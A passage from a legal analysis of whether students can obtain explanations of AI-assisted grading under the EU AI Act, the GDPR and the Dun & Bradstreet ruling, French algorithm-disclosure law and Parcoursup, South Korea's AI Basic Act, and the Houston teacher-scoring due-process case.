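Suppose a tutoring program gives pupils feedback all year and produces a report with grades at the end of each unit. The teacher consults these reports when she sets the final grade. The draft includes a nearly identical example and classifies the program as high-risk. The reports support formative assessment, but they also inform a summative grade.

The pupil's right to an explanation is less certain. Her final grade may depend on tests, class participation and the teacher's impressions as well as the reports, so the school could deny that the grade was based "mainly" on the software. Whether the program is high-risk also depends on the purpose its provider intends. If the company sells it only for feedback, the teacher's use of the reports for grading does not by itself make it high-risk.

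Under Article 25, an organisation that changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk is treated as its provider. This could easily happen to a school that adopts a general chatbot for marking exams. The school might then unexpectedly become responsible for documentation and testing that only the chatbot's developer could realistically carry out. The Omnibus strengthened the original developer's duty to help the new provider with technical documentation and access for testing. But the duty does not apply if the developer has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer can therefore prohibit exam marking in its terms of use, and it then has no duty to help a school that ignores them.

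The draft's treatment of exam monitoring is harder to defend. In one example, a human proctor watching an online exam sees a student look away repeatedly and type in a suspicious pattern. He checks his suspicion with an AI system trained on known cases of cheating. The system flags her behaviour as consistent with cheating and identifies unusual keystrokes and mouse movements. He may then start a formal investigation. The European Commission considers the system exempt because it improves the result of a completed human activity.

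This example conflicts with the draft's own tests. A suspicion is not a completed assessment. The draft also requires an improvement to leave the affected person's position unchanged, but this report could lead to an investigation. A system that judges from a student's keystrokes whether she cheated also seems to evaluate her behaviour from personal data, which is the definition of profiling and would rule out any exemption. If the final guidelines keep the example, a student first flagged by software would have a right to an explanation, but one first noticed by a proctor would not, even though both might face the same report.

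The draft's passage on plagiarism is the most relevant to AI-text detectors. It places checks on homework, essays and other assignments outside the fourth use because students usually write them unsupervised and the check comes after submission. The draft does not name AI-text detectors, but a detector that a teacher runs on a submitted essay fits this description closely.

An exam written under supervision is a less clear case. The draft counts plagiarism as prohibited behaviour and accepts that monitoring can be "asynchronous", which could include analysing a recording later. But a system must both monitor and detect to be high-risk, and a detector that analyses only the finished text does not monitor. Its provider would probably argue successfully that it is not high-risk.

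A student could also argue that the detector took part in evaluating her learning outcomes if its score lowered her mark. But the draft describes such an evaluation as measuring knowledge and skills against a standard, and a detector estimates only who or what wrote the text. Her argument would be much stronger if the detector were built into a grading platform that used its score to propose a lower mark, because the detector and the platform would then count as a single system. Her right to an explanation of the same score could therefore depend on the product that generated it.

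According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission reviewed the Annex III list in May 2026 and concluded that it needed no immediate changes.

### Whether a student can use Article 86 now

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Union's Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including education. According to its recitals, the reason was delays in setting up national authorities and preparing technical standards. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated that month.

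The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain Articles 6, 13, 14 and 26. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, on monitoring and enforcement, and the Omnibus did not change its date, so it took effect with most of the Act on 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* still lists that date. The right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems is therefore formally in force before Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk.

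A student could argue that the delay does not affect her right to an explanation, because Parliament and the Council postponed particular sections of the AI Act and left Article 86 unchanged. Annex III already lists the educational uses, so a school can check whether its grading software is listed. The reasons for the delay also have little to do with her request, since a school does not need a European technical standard to describe how it reached its own decision.

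The school would reply that Article 86 covers only the high-risk systems on the list. Article 6 sets out which listed systems are high-risk and who qualifies for an exemption. Until Article 6 applies, the school cannot be legally certain that its grader is high-risk, and the grader's provider has no duty to supply the information needed for an explanation.

The transitional rule in Article 111(2) considerably strengthens the school's position. If a high-risk system was on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, the Act, including Article 86, applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly from that date onwards. Operators include deployers such as schools. Any grading system that a school uses in December 2026 is already on the market before the rules apply. A student can ask for an explanation today, and the school may choose to give one,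 but she probably cannot insist on it under Article 86.

This rule will still matter after 2027 because it protects a type of product, not just the copies already sold. According to a recital in the Omnibus, a company that has lawfully put one unit on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same model without additional obligations as long as the design stays the same. If a company releases an essay grader in November 2027, a private school could buy it in 2029 and still owe its students no explanation under Article 86.

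The protection ends when a system's design changes significantly, but the Omnibus does not define a significant change. The definition could determine whether graders built on language models stay protected, since a vendor may replace the underlying model every few months. A new model can give the same essay a different mark for different reasons, which is a good argument for calling the change significant. A vendor might answer that the product's purpose, its marking criteria and what the teacher sees have stayed the same.

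Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. Many state schools and public universities would presumably count as public authorities, but the Act does not define the term for this purpose, and the legal status of universities varies between member states. Private schools have no equivalent deadline, so a state school student and a private school student given the same mark by the same unchanged grading system could have different rights in 2031.

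## The GDPR and the Dun and Bradstreet judgment: how much content a court has specified

The AI Act does not specify what an explanation must contain. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, is almost as vague, but judges have begun to clarify it. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what explanation a person can demand when a computer has made a decision about them. The case concerned a credit score, so we can only infer what it implies for school marks.

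### When the right applies

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

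A school that fits none of the exceptions must not let software decide alone, even if the school explains the result well. A state school would probably need a law that authorises automated marking, while a private university might rely on its contract with the student. Consent seems a poor basis if a student who refuses gets no grade.

Article 15(1)(h) adds the right to an explanation, which lets a person subject to such a decision ask the controller, the organisation responsible for the processing, for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to provide the same information without being asked, and Article 12 requires plain language, especially for children.

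If a teacher's signature were always enough to make a decision human, the word "solely" would exclude most marks. A 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA makes it doubtful whether a signature is always enough. Richard de la Tour (2024), who advised the Court as Advocate General by proposing a ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, summarises the SCHUFA ruling. Under it, an agency that calculates a score automatically is already taking an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on that score when deciding whether to give someone a contract.

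By analogy, the grader's proposed 55 could be the decision if the teacher merely confirms it, though probably not if she marked the essay herself first. A teacher who reads every essay but changes one mark in a hundred is harder to classify, because she may be deferring to the software or the software may be good. A school could find out which by having her mark a sample without seeing the proposed marks.

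The analogy is also imperfect because SCHUFA passed its scores to other companies, whereas a grading company usually works on the school's behalf. A court could therefore treat the software and the teacher as parts of one decision that includes a human step. The SCHUFA judgment addressed the risk that a person only nominally makes a decision that a score has largely settled. The same risk exists in a school, which favours the student.

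Article 15(1)(h) requires the information "at least" for decisions under Article 22, so the duty may extend to other decisions. But the Court's 2025 judgment covers only decisions under Article 22.

### A ten-euro phone contract

A mobile phone operator refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data-protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrets protected it from having to say more, and lost in October 2019.

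Dun and Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The Austrian court found that this did not enable her to understand how the company had arrived at her score. The information also appeared to be wrong. The company sent her a score indicating very good credit standing, but she had been refused a contract because she was assessed as unable to afford 10 euros a month. An explanation of that score would therefore not have accurately explained the refusal.

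The 2019 ruling was final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had already told CK enough. She challenged this before Vienna's administrative court. That court had to determine exactly what the company must hand over, so it appointed an expert and then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

### The expert's list and the Court's answer

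The table applies the expert's proposed minimum list to the failed essay. The last column gives the position of the Court of Justice of the EU.

| Expert's minimum | For the essay | Court of Justice |
|---|---|---|
| The personal data used | Her text, and her scores of 5, 3 and 4 | She must be able to understand which of her data the system used |
| The mathematical formula | 30 + 3 × argument + 2 × evidence + 1 × language | A complex formula alone is not enough, and the full algorithm is not necessarily required |
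| The value given to her for each factor | 15, 6 and 4 marks | Not specified |
| The ranges of data that receive the same value | Which essays get a 3 for evidence | Not specified |

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check the answer, so the company would have had to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. According to Richard de la Tour, the expert's report asked for at least 25 comparable cases, with names.

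The Court of Justice of the EU required an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result, but it did not adopt this list or write its own. French law does set out such a list for some public decisions. The explanation the Court requires must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not concise and intelligible enough. The controller must explain the system even when it is complex.

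The Court reasoned from the purpose of the right. People can't effectively contest a decision, or even give their point of view on it, without understanding the reasons for it. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that the Vienna court could find a counterfactual explanation sufficient, telling CK how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. The Court left that choice to the Vienna court, so the judgment does not establish a general rule that a counterfactual is enough.

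The words "actually applied" make faithfulness part of the legal duty, so a merely plausible explanation of the score would not meet it. The Court also held that the company must explain how it obtained the "actual" profile, including why that profile differed from the favourable score it had sent to CK.

But CK did not get a clear right to test the explanation. Richard de la Tour had proposed that the information be complete enough for her to verify a causal link between the method and the result. He also broadly agreed with an earlier Advocate General, who thought that controllers should generally disclose the factors and their weights "on an aggregate level". The Court adopted Richard de la Tour's phrase "a genuine right to an explanation" but neither of these more specific requirements. It said only that the general right of access lets people check whether their personal data are correct.

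### What the student could expect

Suppose that the software's mark counts as a solely automated decision and that failing the essay affects the student significantly. The Court did not discuss how serious a decision must be, so the loss of a ten-euro phone contract tells us little about how a judge would treat one essay. With those conditions met, the following letter from the school would probably pass:

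> The software scored the text of your essay from 0 to 10 on argument, evidence and language. You got 5 for argument, 3 for evidence and 4 for language. Argument counts most towards the mark and language least. Your mark was 55, and you would have passed with a 6 for evidence or a 7 for argument.

This one would probably fail:

> Our AI system assessed your essay against all the published criteria and gave each appropriate weight. Your mark was 55, below the pass mark of 60.

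The inadequate letter resembles what Dun & Bradstreet told CK about equal weighting. It includes neither the criteria nor the scores, and the student could not use it to argue that the software had made a mistake. Although the formula is not the kind of complex formula the Court had in mind, sending her only that would probably be inadequate too, because it leaves out her scores.

Even the better letter has a weakness. The Court was thinking of changes to a person's data, such as a different address or date of birth in a credit profile. In the essay example, the student's data are the words she wrote, and the 3 for evidence is the software's judgement of them. A strict court might therefore want to know what she would have had to write to get a 6. A school could answer if the software counted sources, but it would struggle if a model had produced the 3 directly from the text.

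A school could also choose an unhelpful counterfactual. A language score of 9 would have given the student exactly 60, so the school could truthfully tell her that she would have passed with better language. She might then spend weeks on her grammar, unaware that two more points for argument would have been enough. The court did not specify which counterfactual to give, or how many. A duty to disclose the weights, as the Advocates General had suggested, would make such a selection much harder to hide.

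Some of the information in the first letter may be available even if a teacher genuinely decided the mark, because the general right of access to personal data does not depend on Article 22. The Court of Justice of the EU treated CK as entitled under that right to the credit profile the company had generated about her. By the same reasoning, a student should usually be able to obtain her 5, 3 and 4 if the school or its supplier has stored them, though not necessarily their weights. By contrast, the pupils graded by Ofqual's model in 2020 could read the published formula but did not have the inputs.

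### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice of the EU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must give the information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if the explanation contains other people's personal data, as the expert's comparison cases would. The controller may not refuse all information because of such a conflict.

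This prevents a grading company from withholding an explanation merely by claiming a trade secret, but the student may still not see everything. Richard de la Tour records the Vienna court's concern that if only a judge sees the details, the person affected may be unable to check the explanation or contest the decision.

A few disclosed scores could be enough to reveal the essay grader's secret formula. The formula has four unknown numbers, the starting value of 30 and the three weights, and four students with suitably different scores could work them out by comparing their letters. The company might therefore object even to releasing individual scores, and an authority would have to decide whether a student's interest in understanding a failed essay outweighs the risk of revealing the formula. For a formula this simple, the student's interest should probably prevail, since a competitor could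 easily invent a similar one. A few disclosed scores would reveal much less about a large model.

Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had to explain its own calculation, whereas a school may buy its grader from a supplier. The school is probably the controller and owes the student the explanation, but it may be unable to give an honest one if its contract does not give it access to the supplier's information. Data-protection authorities are in a stronger position because Article 58 lets them demand information from both the controller and a company that processes data on its behalf.

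An authority or court can take years, however, while a student who needs a corrected grade before the university term starts has a few weeks. CK won her final ruling in October 2019, but in February 2025 her case was still going back to Vienna for a decision on what the company had to tell her.

### Graders built on language models

A large language model that marks the essay directly has no short list of factors to vary, because its input is the whole text, which can be changed in countless ways. The school cannot use this complexity as an excuse for not explaining the mark, but the judgment does not specify how to produce the explanation.

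The school could add two sources to the essay, run both versions through the grader many times, since marks can vary from run to run, and report the difference between the average marks. The added sources might also strengthen the argument or change the style, so the school could not be sure which of these changes had affected the mark. Still, "with two more sources, your essay would typically have received 61" is a testable statement about the grader's behaviour. It comes close to what the Court suggested for credit profiles, although a judge might object that it leaves out the principles the grader applied.

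A paragraph of reasons written by the model itself is much easier to produce but harder to defend. It may be concise and easy to read, as the Court requires, without describing the procedure "actually applied". A student who objected on this ground would probably need an expert to prove that the paragraph was false. A grader that first labels the ideas in an answer and then adds up points, like the one Kim and colleagues built, would make compliance easier because the school could report the labels and vary them to show how the grade would change.

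Schools also have a simpler legal option, which is to have a teacher make the decision. If the teacher's review is genuine, Article 22 no longer applies, and the student probably loses the right to an explanation of the software's logic. A person then judges her essay, but she may have no right to know how the software influenced that judgement unless she can use Article 86 of the AI Act.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

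In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a Digital Omnibus to amend the GDPR, separate from the omnibus that delayed parts of the AI Act. The proposal would have rewritten Article 22 to state when solely automated decisions are permitted, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

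Member states' governments resisted this change in the Council. EDRi, in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), welcomed an early compromise that appeared to drop it. The Council presidency's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (Council of the EU, 2026), confirms that the revised text keeps the prohibition and its exceptions. But the revised text makes the contract exception easier to use, because an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have taken it instead. A private university or an online course provider could then more easily justify fully automated marking. State schools that rely on a law instead of a contract would gain little.

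The Commission also wanted to let controllers refuse access requests from people who abuse the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A school might have tried to use this against a student who wanted her scores to appeal a grade. The May compromise, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), instead requires the controller to demonstrate an abusive intention. One of its examples is a deliberate attempt to burden public authorities, which a state school might cite if hundreds of pupils sent the same request on results day. Pupils who only wanted to understand their grades would have a good argument against refusal. The May text does not amend Article 15, so the 2025 judgment would still determine what "meaningful information" means.

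The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, describes the position's main changes to the GDPR and does not mention automated decisions, so the compromise on Article 22 may well have survived. Parliament has yet to agree its own position. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reported in early October that its political camps were still far apart, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects a position in February. Parliament and the Council can begin negotiating a final text only after Parliament agrees its position, and the current Article 22 applies until they adopt one.

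## France and South Korea: laws that list what an explanation must contain

The GDPR and the AI Act leave the courts to decide what an explanation must contain, and the EU's Court of Justice declined to require a formula. Since 2017, French administrative law has listed four things that a public authority must tell a person who asks about an algorithmic decision. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a shorter list. Both laws have large gaps in education. France exempts most university admissions from its list, and the Korean provision on student assessment does not mention universities.

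### The four items in the French code

A 2016 law added Article L. 311-3-1 to the French code on relations between the public and the administration. Under the article, an authority that bases an individual decision on an algorithm must say so in the decision. If the person concerned asks, the authority must also disclose the algorithm's rules and the main features of how the algorithm was applied.

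Unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, the article also applies when an algorithm only helps an official decide, according to *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024), a report by the Defender of Rights, the French institution that protects users of public services. It also covers algorithms that don't use AI. The report counts a spreadsheet that works out someone's benefit entitlement as an algorithm, so a statistical formula like Ofqual's would qualify.

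The four items come from the Premier ministre's *Décret no 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017), which added Article R. 311-3-1-2. Suppose a French state school had used the essay grader. The table applies the list to the grader's formula and to a large language model that marks the essay directly.

| What the student may ask for | Formula | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| The degree and manner of the algorithm's contribution | The grader proposed 55, and the teacher confirmed it | The model proposed 55, and the teacher confirmed it |
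| The data processed and their sources | Scores of 5, 3 and 4, which software derived from her essay | Her essay, the marking criteria and the school's instructions |
| The parameters and, where applicable, their weighting, applied to her situation | Argument 3 × 5 = 15, evidence 2 × 3 = 6, language 1 × 4 = 4 | Billions of numbers, none of which is a weight for evidence |
| The operations carried out | 30 + 15 + 6 + 4 = 55, below the pass mark of 60 | Billions of calculations, or "the model read the essay and produced a mark" |

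If the school uses the formula, it can provide everything on the list in a few lines. The student also learns more than the EU court guaranteed her. Because she has the weights, the school cannot lead her to focus on her grammar by choosing an unhelpful counterfactual.

The "operations carried out" arguably include those of the software that gave her a 3 for evidence. But if that software is a language model, the school faces the problem described in the last column.

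The first two items on the list work for a language model, but the last two do not. The school could argue that the words "where applicable" excuse it from reporting weights that the model does not have. It can describe the operations either in a way that nobody can understand, which the decree rules out by requiring an "intelligible form", or in a way that is true of every essay. The list does at least exclude a paragraph of reasons that the model wrote about its own mark, because even a convincing one contains neither parameters nor operations.

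The rules are stricter if no person takes part in the decision. French data-protection law then requires the authority to have enough control over the algorithm to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled the case of the person affected. According to slides from Etalab (2020), the government's open-data department, since July 2020 such a decision is void if it does not mention the algorithm.

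France's Constitutional Council set further limits in 2018, which its *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) summarises. An authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval, or on one whose workings the authority must keep secret. A language model with fixed parameters does not revise its rules while it marks, so it might satisfy the first limit. But on a natural reading of the law, a school that cannot explain a mark in detail should not let the model decide alone.

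### What happens when people ask

*L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of these rights. In 2023 the research programme behind the study sent requests about 14 algorithms used by public bodies and companies, relying on Article L. 311-3-1 and related rights of access. Only six requests received a substantive reply, and five of those replies were refusals. The other came from the public employment agency, which disclosed the source code it used to prioritise jobseekers' emails. Under the 2017 decree, an authority that does not reply within a month is treated as having refused the request.

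The researchers also collected 163 court rulings that cited the article, dating from June 2022 to August 2024. All but two were about social benefits, and one lawyer with a background in technology law brought about 90 per cent of the cases. Only one court annulled a decision for not mentioning an algorithm.

The courts usually reasoned that an algorithm had selected the claimant for inspection but an official had then decided whether she owed money. In 37 rulings, they treated the required notice as a formality that did not affect the decision's validity. In five rulings, they criticised claimants for not proving that an algorithm was involved, although the claimants should have learned this from the notice they never received.

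The only education case was about Affelnet, the software that assigns pupils to upper secondary schools. The claimants argued that it had determined the decision on a change of school. In 2022 a Bordeaux court rejected the argument because it found that Affelnet did not handle places in the year group concerned. The Defender of Rights receives few complaints about algorithms, partly, it says, because people cannot see how authorities reach decisions. It still singles out Affelnet as a possible source of systemic problems.

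The student with the failed essay would have a better argument than the benefit claimants, because her grader proposed the decision itself, whereas the benefits algorithm only selected whom to inspect. She could still lose. Eight of the rulings imply that the article covers only decisions based solely on an algorithm, which Ducros and colleagues consider a confusion with data-protection law. In five others, including one from the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, the courts said that partial reliance is enough.

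### How Parcoursup ranks applicants

Most applicants to French higher education use a national platform called Parcoursup. In 2025, 980,000 people registered on it, including 650,000 in their final year of school, according to *Mission flash sur Parcoursup* (Courbon and Gumbs, 2026), a report by two members of the National Assembly.

Parcoursup replaced an older platform in 2018. When officially non-selective courses were oversubscribed, the older platform sorted applicants by education district, order of preference and family situation, then drew lots to break ties. In 2017 the data-protection authority objected that the process was fully automated and that people who complained received a standard reply that did not explain the algorithm.

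Under Parcoursup, as the Conseil constitutionnel describes it, applicants normally choose up to ten courses without ranking them. A committee for each course ranks its applicants. A national algorithm then turns these rankings into the order of offers, adjusting it for quotas such as a minimum share of scholarship holders.

The ministry published the national algorithm in May 2018 but left out the rules by which each course compared its applicants. Senator Jacques Grosperrin had already predicted that publishing the algorithm would be of very limited interest, because the important choices happen in the committees. England's published model did contain the rule that determined pupils' grades, although pupils lacked the inputs.

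Many committees start with a spreadsheet. The ministry offers one that has three kinds of column:

- school and exam grades, which the committee multiplies by coefficients of its choice;
- the assessment that the applicant's school has written;
- a mark that the committee must give after examining the file.

The committee can change marks by hand if it records a short comment. Half of all courses used this spreadsheet in 2019.

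Parcoursup's ethics committee, an independent body that reports to parliament, rejected the popular name "local algorithms" for these tools. It argued that a spreadsheet only sets the order in which an admissions committee looks at files, since the law requires the admissions committee to examine each file individually. But France's Court of Auditors found in February 2020 that the admissions committees' work was increasingly automated and that the expectations they had published did not always match the settings they used.

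A weighted spreadsheet is about as easy to explain as the essay formula, so a university could supply all four items on the French list. Parliament nevertheless exempted these decisions, which the government justified by saying that committees need to deliberate in secret. Article L. 612-3 of the education code treats the general duties as met if applicants know that they may request the criteria and methods used to examine their application and the pedagogical reasons for the decision. Applicants have one month after a refusal to make the request.

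### The students' union and the 2020 decision

The students' union UNEF wanted to see the universities' own algorithms. A court in Guadeloupe ordered the University of the Antilles to hand over its procedures and source code, but the Conseil d'État overturned the order in June 2019. It interpreted the exemption to mean that only applicants could ask for access, and only about their own applications. UNEF then used similar cases against the universities of Réunion and Corsica to challenge the exemption itself.

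The Conseil constitutionnel's *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* (2020) recognised a constitutional right of access to administrative documents. It based the right on the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, under which society may hold public officials to account. But it upheld the exemption because secrecy protects the committees' independence and the law does not let them rely on an algorithm alone.

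The Council also pointed out that applicants can already see a course's general criteria before they apply. After a refusal, they can find out how the institution ranked and weighted those criteria, and the reasons for the decision in their own case. The Council said that the institution's reply "can" include the criteria an algorithm used, but did not say that it must.

Outsiders such as UNEF can request the general criteria too. But the exemption would have denied them any information about the criteria and methods that institutions had actually used, even after admissions had closed. The Council found this disproportionate, so it attached a condition to the exemption. Once the national procedure ends, each institution must publish the criteria it used to examine applications and say to what extent it used algorithms.

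The condition is narrower than a right of access to the algorithms themselves, which is how UNEF's press release *Parcoursup* (2020) presented the ruling. A university could arguably satisfy the condition by writing that it considered grades, motivation and the school's assessment, and that it used a spreadsheet to prepare the ranking, without revealing any coefficients.

### What the universities have published

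Judged by the number of reports, compliance looks good. In a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the ministry counts more than 11,000 reports a year and says all of them are available on the platform's course pages. *Mémo n°7* (2025), a note from the regional education office DRAIO des Hauts de France, still reminds institutions of the obligation and tells them how to enter the report.

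The reports may not explain much. When the ethics committee presented its findings in March 2024, its president, Gilles Roussel, said that the ranking criteria still needed to be more transparent and that many possible improvements had not been made, according to News Tank's *Parcoursup : « Continuer à améliorer la transparence des critères de classement »* (2024).

Two years later, Courbon and Gumbs found that most committees use automated tools and that it is not clear enough how these tools apply the selection criteria. AFP's *Parcoursup, une réussite technologique mais un échec politique selon un rapport parlementaire* (2026) reports that they want each course to state at which stage it considers each criterion. This would matter to an applicant who spends days on a cover letter. If the committee first sorts by grades and reads only the top 500 files closely, it could reject her without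 considering her motivation, even though motivation is one of its criteria.

Some courses apparently publish nothing. In April 2026, six years after the constitutional decision, the *8e rapport annuel au Parlement* (2026) of the Comité éthique et scientifique de Parcoursup et Mon Master recommended requiring every course to supply a report on the previous year's applications and penalising those that do not. The committee evidently thought the existing duty was not enough.

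The same report recommends that the ministry publish the rules for ranking the platform's search results, because the ranking can influence which courses young people consider. The four-item list would not cover these results, because they are not individual decisions.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea regulates AI systems through a single general law, which sets special duties for "high-impact" AI. According to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, high-impact uses include student assessment in early childhood, elementary and secondary education. An AI system that grades school essays is therefore in a listed field.

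That item does not cover the same grader at a university. A comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum (2025) shows that it is much narrower than the EU's category of education and vocational training. The Korean list also includes decisions by public institutions that affect the public, which a student at a national university might try to invoke. A presidential decree can add more fields.

For high-impact AI, the operator must provide a "meaningful explanation" of the system's outcomes and of the key criteria and principles behind them, along with a summary of the training data, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). It must also arrange human oversight and document its safety measures. For the failed essay, an explanation might read as follows:

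> The system gave your essay 55 out of 100. It assesses argument, evidence and language, and argument counts most. Its developer trained it on 20,000 teacher-marked essays by secondary school pupils.

The last sentence gives her a summary of the training data, which the French list does not clearly require. The French item on data covers what the system processed in her case. The summary could show, for example, that the grader had learned only from essays by much older pupils. But the Korean explanation need not include her own scores or the weights applied to them, so every pupil in the class could receive the same text apart from the mark. The Korean list also omits the algorithm's share in the decision, so she might not learn whether her teacher had read the essay.

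A French authority must explain a decision if the person it concerns asks, while a Korean operator must prepare and carry out an explanation plan. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, the plan should cover the final outputs and their main criteria, the model's limitations, and how users should interpret the model. The operator should also keep an internal overview of the training data, which it need not share with pupils.

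Who receives an explanation also depends on who counts as a user. If the company that sells the grader is the operator and the school is its user, the company could explain the system to the school without telling the pupil anything. *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (2026) discusses the ministry's choices on this point under the heading "Tweaking Who Protects Whom".

The law requires the plan only "to the extent technically feasible". This limit is understandable, because companies cannot supply explanations that current methods cannot produce. But it means that a company selling a language model may have to explain much less than one selling a readable formula, which must account for its criteria in full. The limit would be less harmful if regulators asked whether the mark could feasibly be explained using any suitable grader, including one that adds up checkable points. A company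 could then not excuse a missing explanation by pointing to the model it had chosen.

Companies currently risk little by giving poor explanations. The ministry refused to suspend the duties but promised to suspend fines temporarily, as Yoo (2025) reports in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. The US International Trade Administration describes a grace period of at least one year, during which the ministry will generally not investigate or fine anyone except in cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations. Wrongly failing a student's essay is unlikely to count as serious harm. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* criticises the government for delaying the law's consequences and reducing its reach.

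### Whether a list is better than a general duty

A list makes an inadequate explanation easier to recognise. If a school tells a student only that its AI gave each criterion "appropriate weight", she may need a lawyer to argue that this is not "meaningful information" under the GDPR, but she or an inspector without technical training could see that it leaves out the weights the French list requires. A list can also affect which AI graders schools buy, since one that cannot supply the required items exposes the school to complaints as soon as it is used.

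The main objection is that an institution can supply every item on the list without helping the person understand the decision. A university could send a refused applicant 40 columns of accurate grades and coefficients, and she might still be unable to tell which ones led to the refusal. If the deciding factor was the committee's mark of 11 out of 20 for her file, the table would show the mark and its coefficient but not why the committee chose it. The admissions exemption is better on this point because it entitles her to the pedagogical reasons. She needs both the calculation, to check for errors, and the reasons, to dispute the judgement.

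Parcoursup's public reports partly support the objection, since thousands of them have not made the rankings clear. But those reports never had to contain the four items, so they show only that institutions can meet a vague requirement to publish "criteria" without saying much, not that a detailed list fails. The requests that Ducros and colleagues describe mostly failed because the organisations refused or did not reply. Few people seem to have received the full French list, so it is hard to know how well it would inform them.

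Penalties and a body that pursues complaints could fix the problem of ignored or refused requests. Language models are harder to cover with a law that lists what an explanation must contain, because a school cannot report the weight given to each factor if no such weights exist. A legislature can excuse these systems, as South Korea does where an explanation is not technically feasible, or accept that schools may not use them for certain decisions. France comes close to the second option, but only for fully automated decisions. A French school can avoid the strictest rules by adding a teacher's review, and a student who asks for the parameters behind her mark may then get no usable answer.

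## The United States: due process, state rules and withdrawn federal guidance

The United States has no general federal law that entitles people to an explanation of an algorithmic decision. Students have to rely on the Constitution, a 1974 law on student records and state rules, including two sets that take effect on 1 January 2027. The court ruling closest to the case of the failed essay involved teachers who risked losing their jobs over a score they could not check.

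### How Houston scored its teachers

From 2011, the Houston Independent School District in Texas rated many of its teachers with a value-added model, which estimates how much a teacher contributed to her students' test results. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), describes the method. The software compared the average growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then took account of the standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate was:

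Teacher Gain Index = value-added score ÷ standard error

An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories, "well below" expected growth. Suppose two teachers both had a value-added score of −3. With a standard error of 1.6, the first would get an index of −1.88 and a rating of "below". With a standard error of 1.4, the second would get an index of −2.14 and a rating of "well below", only because her score was estimated more precisely.

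In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a contract. It also aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, but only 20 to 25 per cent of them left each year.

Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to them. They did not receive the software or all the test scores behind the calculation, because SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets. The district could not see how SAS calculated the scores either (Education Week, 2017). An expert for the teachers had far more access to the code than any teacher but still could not reproduce the scores.

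Even a known mistake was hard to correct. The district told teachers that changing one person's information would mean paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change all the other scores. A teacher therefore could not be sure of her own score without the data behind everyone else's, and unlike England's pupils in 2020, she did not have the full formula.

### What the court decided

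The Fourteenth Amendment bars states from taking someone's property without due process, and a teacher's contract can count as property. Under earlier rulings that applied in Houston, a public school that dismisses a teacher must give the reason in enough detail for her to show any error. The court found that Houston's teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. It relied on a 1982 case about air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory had destroyed the samples, so the controllers could not run their own tests, and a description of the laboratory's methods was not enough.

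The district argued that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. The court did not believe that an officer could freely disregard the score the district used to define an ineffective teacher.

This standard is demanding, but it concerns checking a score rather than understanding it. With all the code and data, a teacher could have hired an expert to recompute her index and still not have known what to do differently in class. The EU court in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* instead asked for an explanation that an ordinary person can follow, without a clear right to test it. The Texas court was also blunter about trade secrets. SAS could keep them, but a public agency has to give up the policy if a secret algorithm prevents it from offering due process.

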